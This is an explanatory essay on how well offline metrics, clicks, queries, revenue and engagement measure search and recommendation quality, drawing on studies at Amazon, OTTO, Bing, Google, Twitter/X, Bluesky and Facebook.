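But interleaving cannot show whether total sales rise. A customer who needs a kettle may buy one whichever ranker supplies the list, and interleaving credits the ranker that placed the chosen kettle higher. Jannach and Jugovac cite an improved news recommender that took clicks from other parts of the website, leaving overall activity unchanged. An A/B test can reveal this displacement because each group uses only one version.

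Reports of success can also make offline metrics look more dependable than they are. *Applying deep learning to Airbnb search* (acolyer, 2019) reports that nDCG and bookings both rose as Airbnb deployed new search models. But the first neural network it deployed had no effect on bookings. Failed attempts also outnumbered successful ones, and a chart of deployed models leaves out most of the failures.

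Sometimes the offline score is accurate but the live system does not run the model as tested. sysdesign-wiki's *Bridging the Gap* (2026) summarises a case at Pinterest, where new models for predicting which advertisements lead to sales reduced offline error by 20% to 45%, but advertisers' cost per sale stayed the same or rose slightly. Pinterest's engineers traced the problem partly to differences between the data the models received in training and in live use, and partly to mismatched versions of two components. In such cases, developers need to fix the live system rather than the metric.

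Whether offline gains hold up also depends on the model's place in the larger system. *Scaling Laws for Online Advertisement Retrieval* (2024) examined an advertising system that first gathers candidate advertisements in several ways and then narrows them down. It reports that offline metrics correlated more closely with revenue at the narrowing stage than at the gathering stage, where a better model supplies only some of the candidates.

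### Clicks and orders at OTTO

The same offline gain can improve one online metric and worsen another. In *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, Wilm and Normann (2025) tested this at OTTO, a German online shop. They trained one recommender with an adjustable balance between predicting what shoppers would click and predicting what they would order. They then randomly divided users into five groups and gave each group a different balance for two weeks in 2024. Each group received about 5.3 million impressions.

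The main offline metric was recall at 20, the share of clicks in stored data where the recommender had ranked the clicked product in its top 20. A setting with 1% higher recall received roughly 0.9% more clicks per impression, but the share of clicks that led to an order fell by about 0.2%. Sales still rose because the extra clicks outweighed the lower conversion.

To predict orders, Wilm and Normann introduced order density, which is the share of those correctly predicted clicks that ended in an order. Multiplying the two gives a simple quantity:

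recall × order density = share of all stored clicks that the recommender placed in its top 20 and that led to an order

This product significantly predicted the number of units sold. As at Amazon, the offline metric that matched sales was one that counted orders.

The experiment covered 26.5 million impressions, but its evidence is limited because it compared only five settings of one model. Across those settings, recall rose as order density fell. Almost any quantity that increased steadily from one setting to the next would have predicted clicks about as well. The results help OTTO choose a setting for this recommender, but they don't show that a different recommender with higher recall would sell more.

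### Bias in logged data

Companies compute many offline metrics from logs of what customers clicked or bought, and customers can only choose from what the existing system shows them. A new ranker that promotes products the existing system rarely shows will gain little on these metrics, because the log contains few purchases of those products. TREC's pooling has a similar weakness, but a shop's log is often even narrower because one system selected nearly everything in it.

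Suppose a shop's current ranker puts kettle A first and kettle B far down the list. Of 1,000 customers who see A, 50 buy it. Only 20 customers scroll far enough to see B, and two of them buy it. Customers who see B buy it at twice the rate of those who see A, 10% against 5%, but 50 of the 52 purchases in the log are of A. If each purchase counts as the one relevant result for a query, a ranker that puts A first and B second has an average nDCG of 0.99. A ranker that puts B first and A second scores 0.65, although it might sell more kettles.

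Dividing purchases by the number of times customers saw each product corrects for this bias but makes the labels noisier. With two purchases from 20 views, kettle B's true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 30%. Wilm and Normann note that more complex methods for estimating how an untested system would perform involve the same trade-off between bias and random error. The added noise may be why Amazon's purchase-probability labels did worse than plain purchases, even though they were meant to be fairer. Amazon's candidate rankers may also have resembled the one that produced the logs, in which case there was less bias to correct.

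The bias can reinforce itself. A new recommender trained on the log learns to favour products the old one promoted, and customers' purchases of those products then enter the next log. Jannach and Jugovac warn that such feedback loops make popular items even more popular.

To find out how much incomplete data distorts offline comparisons, researchers need to know what users think of items they would not normally have seen. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand, 2026) uses two datasets that provide some of this information. In the first, 51 active users of the film recommendation site MovieLens said how interested they were in watching films suggested by several algorithms. The second, KuaiRec, records how much of each video people watched on the Chinese platform Kuaishou, with entries for 99.6% of all combinations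 of 1,411 users and 3,327 videos.

Parajuli and colleagues trained 45 recommendation models in various configurations, 97 for MovieLens and 123 for KuaiRec. They ranked the configurations by nDCG twice, once in the usual way on sparse data and once on the fuller data. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Leaving ties aside, it converts directly into directional agreement:

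directional agreement = (1 + τ) / 2

On MovieLens, the highest τ was 0.43, or agreement on about 72% of pairs. The highest τ was 0.29, or about 65%, for the goal that Parajuli and colleagues considered most practically meaningful, placing films of great interest to users in the top ten. The model that did best on the fuller data ranked no higher than 23rd in any of the usual evaluations, so a company that tested only its top few offline candidates on customers would have missed it.

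On KuaiRec, the rank correlation τ was negative for all 27 ways of running the usual evaluation, ranging from −0.17 to −0.59. The two methods therefore ranked only about 20% to 40% of model pairs in the same order, so a developer would usually have done better to choose the model with the lower offline score.

This reversal may not be typical. Parajuli and colleagues did not isolate its cause, but they point out that KuaiRec's data are not in chronological order and that some models treated the share of a video watched as if it were a rating. The fuller datasets are also imperfect standards, because the 51 MovieLens users judged how much they wanted to watch a film, not whether they enjoyed it, and people may finish a video they don't like. Neither comparison included a live test of the models. The results do show that a large log, such as MovieLens's with about 32 million ratings, is not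 enough to make an offline comparison valid.

### Purchases and satisfaction

Even perfect agreement between offline and online metrics would not show that customers are happy with what they bought. If both metrics count purchases, a purchase the customer regrets raises both. Wang and colleagues' online metric counted the units customers bought, so a kettle returned a week later would still count as a success.

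The problem is more serious for hotels. Mavridis, Estevez and Bernardi (2018), in *Learning to Match*, point out that people can stop a disappointing film or return a product, but can do little once they have arrived at a bad hotel. By then, the booking has already counted towards conversion. Guests may give a more considered judgment in a review after their stay, but this can be months after they booked. A short test will end before many of them have travelled.

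Jannach and Jugovac note that when streaming services count how often people start a recommended film, they include people who did not enjoy it. They also describe a field test of mobile game recommendations in which neither views nor downloads reliably predicted sales. Some algorithms favoured games with free trials, and the test did not establish how many people later bought the full version.

Customers may also pay more for what they choose. *The Personalization Paradox* (Kaye, 2025) used Expedia data to study personalised hotel recommendations and found a trade-off. The recommendations can help people find hotels that suit them better, but hotels may then have less reason to compete on price. An A/B test would normally miss any resulting price increase, because both groups choose from the same hotels at the same prices.

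## Do more clicks, queries and revenue mean better results?

Clicks, queries and revenue can all rise whether results get better or worse. Clicks are fairly good evidence when they record one person's choice between results they have seen. Total clicks, queries and revenue are harder to interpret, especially in a short test that ends before dissatisfied users have had time to leave.

### Position and trust

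People click the top result partly because it is at the top. This effect of a result's place on the page is called position bias. For *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) recorded the eye movements of Cornell undergraduates as they searched Google. In the first phase, 34 students searched for the answers to ten questions, and 29 of them produced usable recordings. They looked at the first and second abstracts (the title and short extract shown for each page) almost equally often, but clicked the first far more. Results further down got much less attention, particularly those that students had to scroll to see.

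The simplest explanation would be that Google had put the better result first. To check, the researchers secretly altered the results for some of another 22 students. One group saw the top two results swapped, and another saw the whole list in reverse. Separate judges ordered the abstracts by how promising they looked. Adding together the pages with Google's normal order and those with the top two swapped gives these counts:

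| Judges' view of the top two abstracts | Pages | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second | Clicked both | Clicked neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First is more promising | 64 | 34 | 2 | 2 | 26 |
| Equally promising | 79 | 20 | 4 | 0 | 55 |
| Second is more promising | 56 | 15 | 9 | 4 | 28 |

When the abstracts were equally promising, students who clicked only one chose the first 20 of 24 times. They still chose it 15 of 24 times when the second was more promising. The counts come from few students, so the exact proportions are uncertain, but the preference for the top position is strong.

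Joachims and colleagues attribute the clicks on the top result to trust in Google's ranking, but impatience could produce a similar pattern. Students in the first phase who clicked the top result had looked at the second one beforehand only 57% of the time, so many may have taken the first result that seemed good enough. Either way, many clicks on the top result are weak evidence that it is the best one.

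Clicks also depend on the rest of the list. Students who saw reversed lists clicked less often (0.64 times per query, compared with 0.80) and lower down (at an average rank of 4.03, compared with 2.66). They also clicked on less promising abstracts. A page can therefore get a click in a poor list that it would not get in a good one, so it is risky to treat every click as an endorsement.

Clicks are more informative as comparisons. People mostly read from the top, so someone who skips the second result and clicks the third has probably seen both and preferred the third. Joachims and colleagues treated each click as a preference for the clicked result over every unclicked result above it. In the first phase, these preferences matched the judges' preferences 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 90% for agreement between two judges.

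The researchers also tried treating a click as a sign that the user preferred that result to the unclicked one just below it. This rule seemed accurate on Google's normal lists, but it would have appeared right 62% of the time even for a user who blindly clicked the top result every time, because Google's order was usually sensible. Clicks that agree with the existing order therefore add little evidence that the order is right.

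People choose what to click from the abstract, before seeing the page. When the judges rated the pages in the second phase, their ratings agreed with the preferences derived from clicks 78% of the time, compared with 83% for the abstracts. The difference was not statistically significant, but it is what one would expect if some titles make their pages sound better than they are.

### Missing clicks

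A search can succeed without a click, so fewer clicks can be a good sign. If a search engine starts showing shops' opening hours above the links, clicks will fall because people already have the answer. But in the Cornell experiment, clicks fell because the results were worse. A developer who sees only the fall cannot tell which happened.

Logs can also miss clicks. Kohavi and colleagues describe a test at Microsoft in which extra code ran whenever a user clicked a search result. The code made the site slightly slower, yet users appeared to click more because the system was recording more of their clicks. Some browsers cancel the message that reports a click once they start loading the next page, and the delay gave more of these messages time to arrive.

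### The arXiv.org experiment

In 2008, Filip Radlinski, Madhu Kurup and Thorsten Joachims tested whether they could identify the better of two rankers from usage figures. They took the search engine of arXiv.org, an online archive of scientific papers, and degraded its ranker in steps, so they knew in advance which versions were better. They computed eight measures of how people used each version, including the number of clicks, the time to the first click, how often people reworded their queries and how often they left without clicking.

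None of the eight metrics reliably followed the known order of quality, even though *Comparing the Sensitivity of Information Retrieval Metrics* (Radlinski and Craswell, 2010) notes that the differences in quality were large. The experiment had limited traffic, so a search engine with many more users might detect differences that it missed. More traffic would reduce random variation between users, but it wouldn't show whether a given rise in clicks is good or bad.

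Radlinski, Kurup and Joachims also tried interleaving the rankers' results. With this method, they could identify the better ranker quickly and reliably from clicks on the same search engine.

### How interleaving works

Radlinski and Craswell describe a version called team-draft interleaving, named after the way two captains pick teams for a friendly game. Suppose ranker A returns the results P, Q, R, S, and ranker B returns R, P, T, Q. In each round, a coin toss decides which ranker picks first. Each ranker in turn then adds its highest result that is not yet in the list.

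| Position | Ranker picking | Result added | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, after winning the toss | R | B's top result |
| 2 | A | P | A's top result |
| 3 | A, after winning the second toss | Q | P is already in the list |
| 4 | B | T | R and P are already in the list |

The user sees R, P, Q, T and does not know which ranker supplied each result. If the user clicks R and T, ranker B wins the search two to none. If the user clicks only Q, ranker A wins. If the user clicks Q and T, the rankers tie and the evaluators discard the search. Repeated clicks on the same result count once, and a click counts the same wherever the result appears in the list. After many searches, the evaluators compare how often each ranker has won.

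The coin tosses give both rankers the same chance of supplying the top result, so over many searches neither gains from position bias. Both rankers are also compared on the same person and query. Someone who clicks on everything adds clicks to both sides, whereas in an A/B test a few such people in one group would raise that group's average clicks.

Radlinski and Craswell tested how well interleaving works for the small changes that search companies make. They took five pairs of rankers from the development of a large commercial search engine. Three pairs differed by more than half a point out of 100 on nDCG and average precision, and two by less than 0.2 points. For each pair, they collected 220,000 searches in which users clicked something, and compared the outcome with scores based on about 12,000 queries that trained judges had assessed. The same ranker tended to win under both methods,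 and of the offline metrics they tried, nDCG correlated most strongly with interleaving.

When two rankers differed very slightly, about 50,000 searches with clicks were as reliable as 5,000 judged queries for identifying the better one. A large search engine can easily collect that many searches. With the 50 to 200 queries of a typical TREC evaluation, the ranker that the developers believed was better got the higher nDCG score only 50% to 90% of the time, depending on the pair.

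Interleaving still measures only a relative preference, so one ranker will win even if both are poor. Searches without a click don't count, so a ranker gets no credit for an abstract that answers the question. Misleading abstracts can also distort the count. If someone clicks a disappointing result from ranker A, then returns to the list and finds the answer in a result from ranker B, the search counts as a tie.

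The method also can't evaluate changes that affect the whole page, such as a faster site or a new layout, because both rankers share the page. And it can't show whether either ranker alone would make users return more often, because everyone sees a mixture of the two. A company needs an A/B test to measure that.

### A bug that raised queries and revenue

An A/B test can also give a misleading result if the company chooses the wrong metric. For example, the bug at Bing gave users very poor results but raised queries per user by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%.

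Queries rose because people who didn't find what they wanted had to search again. Revenue rose because the advertisements were now more relevant compared with the ordinary results, so people clicked more of them. Bing's executives had two main long-term goals at the time, a larger share of all web searches and more revenue per search. Kohavi and colleagues remark that if short tests were a good guide to those goals, Bing should have made its results worse on purpose.

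To find a better metric, they broke the number of queries down into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session begins with a query and ends when the user has been inactive on the search engine for 30 minutes. "Queries" here means distinct queries, so a query that a user repeats within half an hour counts once.

The formula shows how queries can rise during a test and fall later. The following numbers are invented:

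| | Users | Sessions per user | Queries per session | Total queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good results | 100 | 10 | 2.0 | 2,000 |
| Poor results, during the test | 100 | 10 | 2.2 | 2,200 |
| Poor results, later | 100 | 8 | 2.2 | 1,760 |

With poor results, each session takes 10% more queries, and total queries rise to 2,200. As people start to use the search engine less, the total falls, and it drops below its starting point once sessions per user fall below about 9.1, a fall of 9%. It would take a fall of about 23% in sessions per user to cancel a 30% rise in revenue per session. A two-week test could easily end before either fall happened.

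Revenue can also rise without any evidence that users are better or worse off. Kohavi and colleagues report a test of six designs for a "Find a home" box on Microsoft's property website. Microsoft earned a fee when visitors clicked through to a partner's site, and the winning design raised revenue per user by almost 10% because more people did so. The metric did not measure whether those people found a suitable home.

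### Sessions per user

The number of users in the formula can't help judge an experiment, because the company decides how many people to put in each group. If queries per session falls, people may be finding answers faster or giving up sooner, so Kohavi and colleagues recommend reducing it only if users complete their tasks. They made the remaining factor, sessions per user, a key part of Bing's criterion for judging experiments, reasoning that satisfied users come back more often.

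This depends on several assumptions. Users must notice the change in quality and respond before the test ends. More sessions must also mean more tasks, but under the 30-minute rule, someone who fails to find a recipe at noon and tries again at one o'clock has two sessions and one task. Kohavi and colleagues would have preferred to count tasks per user, but had no good way to identify tasks. They also assumed that a better experience would eventually attract more users, which an experiment with fixed-size groups cannot test.

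Sessions per user is also hard to measure precisely. A longer test gives a more precise estimate of most metrics, but Kohavi and colleagues found that it barely reduced the uncertainty for sessions per user, so a company has to include more users instead. A team may see no significant change in sessions after a modest loss of quality and wrongly conclude that users did not mind.

For these metrics to reflect quality, people must also be able to go elsewhere, or at least search less, when results get worse. In 2020, Google deliberately worsened its results for about three months to test how people would respond. Its quality score, which was based on human ratings, fell by about one point. Removing Wikipedia from the results would have lowered it by about half a point. Google's worldwide search revenue fell by 0.66% to 0.99%. The judge in the US government's antitrust case against Google treated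 this as evidence that the company could let quality decline without losing much business.

Ryan Moulton, who has worked on Google's search rankings for more than 18 years, objected in posts in May 2025, which Search Engine Roundtable collected. He wrote that people attempt fewer tasks when results are worse, and that the judge had mistaken large numbers for small ones. He also argued that quality and usage are both noisy, so the measured relationship between them understates the real one.

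Moulton's point about noise is reasonable, and even 1% of Google's search revenue is a lot of money. But the loss was small compared with the damage to the results, so a company that relied on revenue alone would have seen little sign of the problem. Bing's revenue, by contrast, rose when its results got worse. Three months may have given Google's users time to search less, but the two companies also degraded their results in different ways, so we can't tell from this comparison why the outcomes differed.

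### Query targets at Google

In early 2019, Google was preparing to set a goal of increasing commercial queries by 2% that year. Its managers discussed the conflict between queries and quality in an email thread, Gomes (2019), *Re*, that later became an exhibit in the antitrust case. Shashi Thakur, a search manager, warned that helping people complete their tasks more efficiently could reduce queries in the short term, although he expected people to search more in the long run.

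Thakur compared Google to a shopping mall. Each shop is a task, each product a customer looks at is a query, and each purchase is a click on an advertisement. If the mall helps customers find things quickly, they may look at fewer products on each visit, but they will return more often. He concluded that his team could not closely optimise the number of queries without abandoning its work on efficiency.

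Google removed the figure from the company's goals before they went out because a colleague, Ellen West, feared that a leak would create expectations among investors. The search managers still discussed an internal target for queries. Nick Fox, another manager, suggested that the team could count changes that increased queries and leave out those that reduced them by making searches more efficient. Thakur questioned how this could work, since both kinds of change affected the same product and users. If Google had adopted the suggestion, the team could have reported progress towards its target while total queries fell.

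Ben Gomes, who then led Google Search, wrote in a draft email he never sent that his team could easily raise queries in the short term in ways that were bad for users, such as by turning off spelling correction. The Star's *Google's 2019 'Code Yellow' blurred line between search, ads* (2023) reports that he later testified that Google would never do these things. The emails show that managers knew how to inflate the metric, but they are not evidence that anyone did so.

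Gomes and Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive he had addressed the draft to, agreed to stop using queries as a metric. According to Search Engine Land, Google then created a new metric that counts groups of queries. The search managers had already been planning to count "journeys" per daily user, where a journey is a whole task such as choosing a pair of shoes. This is close to the tasks per user that Kohavi and colleagues had wanted at Bing. A user who needs five queries to choose the shoes adds no more to the count than one who needs two. But the metric depends on software recognising where one task ends and the next begins, and an increase still doesn't show that people completed their tasks.

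### Advertising in the short and long run

The difference between short-run and long-run effects is easier to see in advertising, because the immediate gain is money. According to someone who worked at Amazon, pop-up advertisements won their A/B tests and stayed on the site for months. The company removed them once it could show that they were reducing customer satisfaction and long-term revenue. The account gives no figures, so it doesn't show how large the losses were.

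Google's search advertising team measured a similar effect with experiments. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied whether the ads people see now affect their willingness to click ads later. They call a decline in that willingness "ads blindness" and an increase "ads sightedness".

Running an ordinary A/B test for longer does not isolate this learning. If the treatment group sees more ads for three months, its clicks in the third month depend on both the number of ads on the page and what people have learned about Google's ads. The effect of the learning is often much smaller than the effect of the extra ads, and seasonal shifts or other system updates can hide it.

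Hohnhold and colleagues solved this by adding a post-period, in which both groups see the same ads after months of seeing different ones. If one group still clicks less, it must be because of what its members saw earlier. But the company can't measure this effect until the treatment ends.

To follow the learning while it happened, the researchers also drew a new random set of users each day and gave them the treatment for that day only. These users had almost always seen the normal ads before. The researchers compared them with people who had received the treatment continuously. Both sets saw the same version on the same day, so a difference in their clicks again reflected past experience. (In practice Google tracked browser cookies, which correspond only roughly to people.)

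*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) found that, across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, users' willingness to click gradually moved to a new level. It rose when the ads people had already seen or clicked were better, and fell when they were worse. Ad quality included how relevant the ads were and how good the linked pages were.

Google acted on these findings in 2011 by changing the auction that selects ads to give more weight to how satisfied people are after clicking an ad. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say the cut benefited both users and the business. A short A/B test would probably have favoured keeping the extra ads.

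These experiments are strong evidence that a short test can overstate the revenue from more ads. They are less direct evidence about users' welfare, because the main outcome was clicks on ads. The team also built a model that predicts long-term effects from short-term measures of ad quality, but they had few data points to build it from because each study typically took about three months. The model did not cover changes to page design, whose effects the researchers found much harder to predict.

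At the antitrust trial in October 2023, a lawyer asked a Google witness why the company didn't show more ads. According to the transcript published by The Capitol Forum (2023), the witness cited this research and said that showing too many ads makes users go away. That claim goes further than the finding about ad blindness, since people can stop clicking ads and keep using Google. The pressure for short-term revenue continued despite the research. In the 2019 email thread, Fox wrote that the advertising team's approach had produced strong revenue growth, but also two and a half screens of ads on some mobile searches.

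More recent evidence suggests that ads may harm users less than the Amazon case implies. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) used a nine-year experiment on Facebook in which some users saw no ads. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, they concluded that people either dislike ads relatively little or get benefits that make up for them, such as discovering products. This doesn't contradict Google's findings, because people who learn to ignore ads may lose very little themselves, even as the company loses clicks it expected.

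## Do people endorse what engagement-based feeds show them?

People endorse most of what engagement-based feeds show them, but hardly more than they endorse a plain list of the newest posts, and less than such a list when the posts are political. In the most direct test, Twitter users wanted 65% of the tweets that the company's algorithm picked for them and 63% of the latest tweets from accounts they followed. For political tweets, the figures were 56% and 60%. Yet people spend considerably more time on feeds ranked by engagement. Someone scrolling through a feed usually has no task to complete, so researchers can't measure success and have to compare what people do with what they say.

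### The Twitter audit

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested Twitter's algorithm from outside the company in February 2023, before it became X. They preregistered their questions and planned analysis before collecting data. They recruited US adults through CloudResearch Connect, a marketplace for paid online work. Participants had to follow at least 50 accounts and visit Twitter several days a week or so. Each person could take part up to four times. After excluding those who failed attention checks, the researchers had 1,730 completed surveys from 806 people.

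Participants installed a browser extension that covered the screen while it collected the first ten tweets in their personalised timeline. At the same time, the researchers downloaded the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. On average, about two of the ten tweets appeared in both timelines. Participants then answered questions about every tweet, with tweets from the two timelines mixed in random order.

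For each tweet, they rated how angry, anxious, happy and sad the author seemed, and how much of each emotion the tweet made them feel. If they considered it political, they also said which way it leaned, whether it was hostile to the left or the right, and how it made them feel about each side. Lastly, they said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like this one:

| Answer | All tweets, newest first | All tweets, algorithm | Political tweets, newest first | Political tweets, algorithm |
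|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 62.6% | 64.8% | 59.8% | 55.7% |
| Indifferent | 24.0% | 21.9% | 24.0% | 22.4% |
| No | 13.4% | 13.3% | 16.2% | 22.0% |

Milli and colleagues scored the answers 1, 0 and −1 and compared each person's averages for the two timelines. Across all tweets, people very slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, by 0.06 standard deviations (p = 0.022). A standard deviation here is the typical spread between users' average scores for the chronological timeline. Among political tweets, people preferred the chronological timeline by 0.18 standard deviations (p = 0.005). The two timelines contained similar numbers of political tweets, so the algorithm must have done slightly better than chronological order on nonpolitical tweets.

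The finding that users did not prefer the algorithm's choices therefore applies only to politics, and even there they wanted more than half of what it chose. But a two-point difference in approval is small compared with the difference in how many tweets people saw. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that in a long-running experiment at Twitter, people with a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer tweets a day.

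The algorithm also chose angrier tweets. Participants judged that 62% of its political tweets expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological timeline, and that 44% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 37%. Across all tweets, expressed anger was 0.47 standard deviations higher. Readers felt angrier (by 0.27 standard deviations) and thought worse of their political opponents (by 0.17), but they also felt happier (by 0.12). The researchers had expected the algorithm to make people happier and less angry, reasoning that Twitter tested its algorithms on whether users came back.

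Anger may not be the only reason people liked the political tweets less. For left-leaning users, who made up three-quarters of the sample, the algorithm doubled the share of political tweets that leaned right, from 8% to 16%. Some of these users may have objected to the hostility, and others to seeing right-leaning tweets at all.

The comparison also depends on what the two timelines contained. A chronological timeline favours accounts that post constantly, such as news agencies, which makes it a weak baseline. Twitter's ranking also may not have reflected engagement alone. Elon Musk's tweets appeared 1,387 times in the algorithm's selections and 151 times in the chronological ones, while the news site Platformer was reporting that Twitter had artificially boosted them, which Musk denied. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and they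 judged tweets one at a time, whereas people normally scroll past many of them.

### Ranking by stated preference

To simulate a feed based on people's answers, Milli and colleagues took the tweets each person had rated and kept the ten they most wanted to see, breaking ties at random. These tweets expressed much less anger than the ones the algorithm chose. Relative to the chronological timeline, expressed anger was 0.11 standard deviations higher in the simulated feed, versus 0.47 in the algorithm's. Hostility towards political opponents was 0.05 higher, versus 0.24, and readers' happiness was 0.44 higher, versus 0.12.

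The drawback of the simulated timeline was that it showed readers fewer tweets from their political opponents, which was almost the only reason it was less partisan. It was less hostile because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side. People apparently disliked hostility mainly when it was aimed at their side, since attacks on the other side made up 33% of the simulated timeline's political tweets, about the same as the 34% in the algorithm's timeline.

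The researchers removed much of this problem with a small change. They built another version that put the less hostile tweet first when someone wanted two equally. The share of political tweets attacking the other side fell to 17%, and people still got just as many tweets they wanted. Ties were common because participants had said yes to nearly two-thirds of roughly 18 different tweets, more than a ten-tweet timeline can hold.

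Nobody used these simulated timelines as a feed, so the simulation can't show whether people would have read the tweets they asked for. The simulated timelines could include only tweets already near the top of one of the other two timelines. Twitter could have drawn on a far larger supply, perhaps including polite tweets from political opponents.

### Newer studies of X and Bluesky

A later study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), compared X's feed with people's values instead of their opinions of individual posts. The researchers recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024. Participants filled in a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as tolerance and hedonism, and installed a browser extension that collected their "Following" feed, with posts from accounts they had chosen, and their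 algorithmic "For You" feed. The researchers then scored the posts on the same values (Stanford HAI, *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You*, 2026).

On X, posts from followed accounts tended to match a user's values, but the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with them. The researchers attribute this to replies. People mostly liked and reposted things they agreed with, but they often replied to argue. Replies were only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but seemed to have an outsized influence on what the algorithm showed next. The pattern was stronger among Democrats, but the researchers could not establish why.

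This was an observational study, so it does not prove that replies caused the mismatch. A conflict of values is also weaker evidence than a participant saying "no" to a tweet, because someone who values tolerance may want to know what intolerant politicians are saying. But Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, largely accepted the explanation, telling critics that predicting replies had been the largest cause of ragebait, posts that provoke people into responding. He said the company had recently raised the weight of predicted replies 15-fold for posts by friends, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. If he is right, much of the problem came from one term in the feed's scoring formula.

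Researchers can control the ranking formula on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes a 2026 paper on an experiment led by William Brady. His team randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election and surveyed them every week. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another showed the newest first. The third, a "diversified" feed, reduced the influence of people who post unusually often, showed fewer toxic posts and favoured constructive ones.

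Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement-based feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content before the election and nearly 80% more afterwards. People who used it came to see their network as more hostile to political opponents. After the election, people with the diversified feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than those with the engagement-based feed did. Brady describes the overall experience as comparable and in some respects better.

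This study is better evidence about enjoyment than the Twitter audit because people used each feed for weeks, but it is weaker evidence about commercial feeds. The engagement-based feed did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared, so the researchers' version may have held attention less well than one a large company has tuned for years. A company whose ranker does raise engagement would have more to lose by switching away from it.

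Feeds may also change the user opinions that researchers rely on to judge them. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned X users to an algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased users' engagement and made their political opinions more conservative. Some people may therefore endorse a feed's posts partly because reading the feed changed their opinions.

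### Hiding toxic posts

Another experiment changed what people saw without changing the platforms' algorithms. George Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jesse McCrosky, Mateusz Stalinski and a co-author had 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube run a browser extension for six weeks in 2022. For a randomly chosen group, the extension hid posts and comments that software predicted at least 20% of people would find rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. One of the researchers describes the results in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center.

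People who saw less toxic content spent about 9% less time a day on Facebook and saw and clicked fewer advertisements. Across all three platforms, a combined measure of engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations. People spent some of the saved time on other social media, such as Reddit. Their own posts also became less toxic.

A company that looked only at engagement would conclude that hiding these posts had made its product worse. To find out whether users would agree, the researchers ran a separate experiment with 4,120 people. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to click through to the comments. The researchers then asked how much people would want to be paid to read similar posts in a future task, reasoning that people ask for more when they expect to dislike the posts. By this measure, some toxic posts made people worse off, but not all did. The extra clicks are therefore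 evidence of curiosity, but provide little evidence about whether people are glad they looked. The results also do not show that everyone would be better off without toxic posts.

### A model with two selves

People can keep scrolling through posts they do not value if they act before they reflect. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to eating potato chips at a party. When a guest empties the bowl, a thoughtful host refills it, assuming the guest wants more, although the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away.

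In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, taking into account what the impulsive self will do there. Each post appeals to the impulsive self with probability p. If it does, the user moves on to the next post without thinking. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay. After each post, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. Until it has had enough, a post is worth v to it on average, and after that, further posts are worth nothing to it. Viewing any post means giving up W, the value of spending the time on something else.

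For a user who opens the app, these assumptions give the following averages:

posts per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value of a session = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the posts the reflective self wanted, and the second covers those the user saw after having had enough. Here is how four imaginary feeds compare when v is 1.5 and W is 1:

| Feed | p | q | Wanted posts | Unwanted posts | Session length | Net value |
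|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.900 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| More satisfying | 0.5 | 0.923 | 13 | 1 | 14 | 5.5 |
| More compulsive | 0.8 | 0.900 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| Very compulsive | 0.9 | 0.900 | 10 | 9 | 19 | −4 |

The more satisfying feed and the more compulsive feed both lengthen the average session from 11 posts to 14. An A/B test that measured time spent would score them equally, although the first makes users better off and the second removes most of the benefit. With the very compulsive feed, a session would last 19 posts and leave the user worse off than doing something else. The user's reflective self foresees this and stops opening the app. A company that keeps making its feed more compulsive would therefore see engagement climb steadily and then collapse as people quit, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey".

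In the model, the company already wants its users to be happy, so better intentions would not solve the problem. Some of what appeals to the impulsive self is harmless. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a host can safely keep refilling the salad, but not the chips. The company needs some evidence other than time spent to tell harmful posts from harmless ones.

The model shows how engagement and welfare could diverge, but not how often they do. It also assumes that people's preferences on reflection are their real ones. Someone who enjoys an hour of silly videos and later calls it a waste of time may be right, or may just feel guilty.

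### The case for ranking by engagement

The best argument for engagement-based feeds is that people return to them. In the model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so return visits are better evidence of value than long sessions. Cunningham and colleagues report the conclusions of a workshop whose 18 participants included staff from seven large platforms. Several platforms had kept some users on chronological feeds for months or years, and those users spent much less time on the platform and were less likely to keep using it. In a three-month test of roughly chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram.

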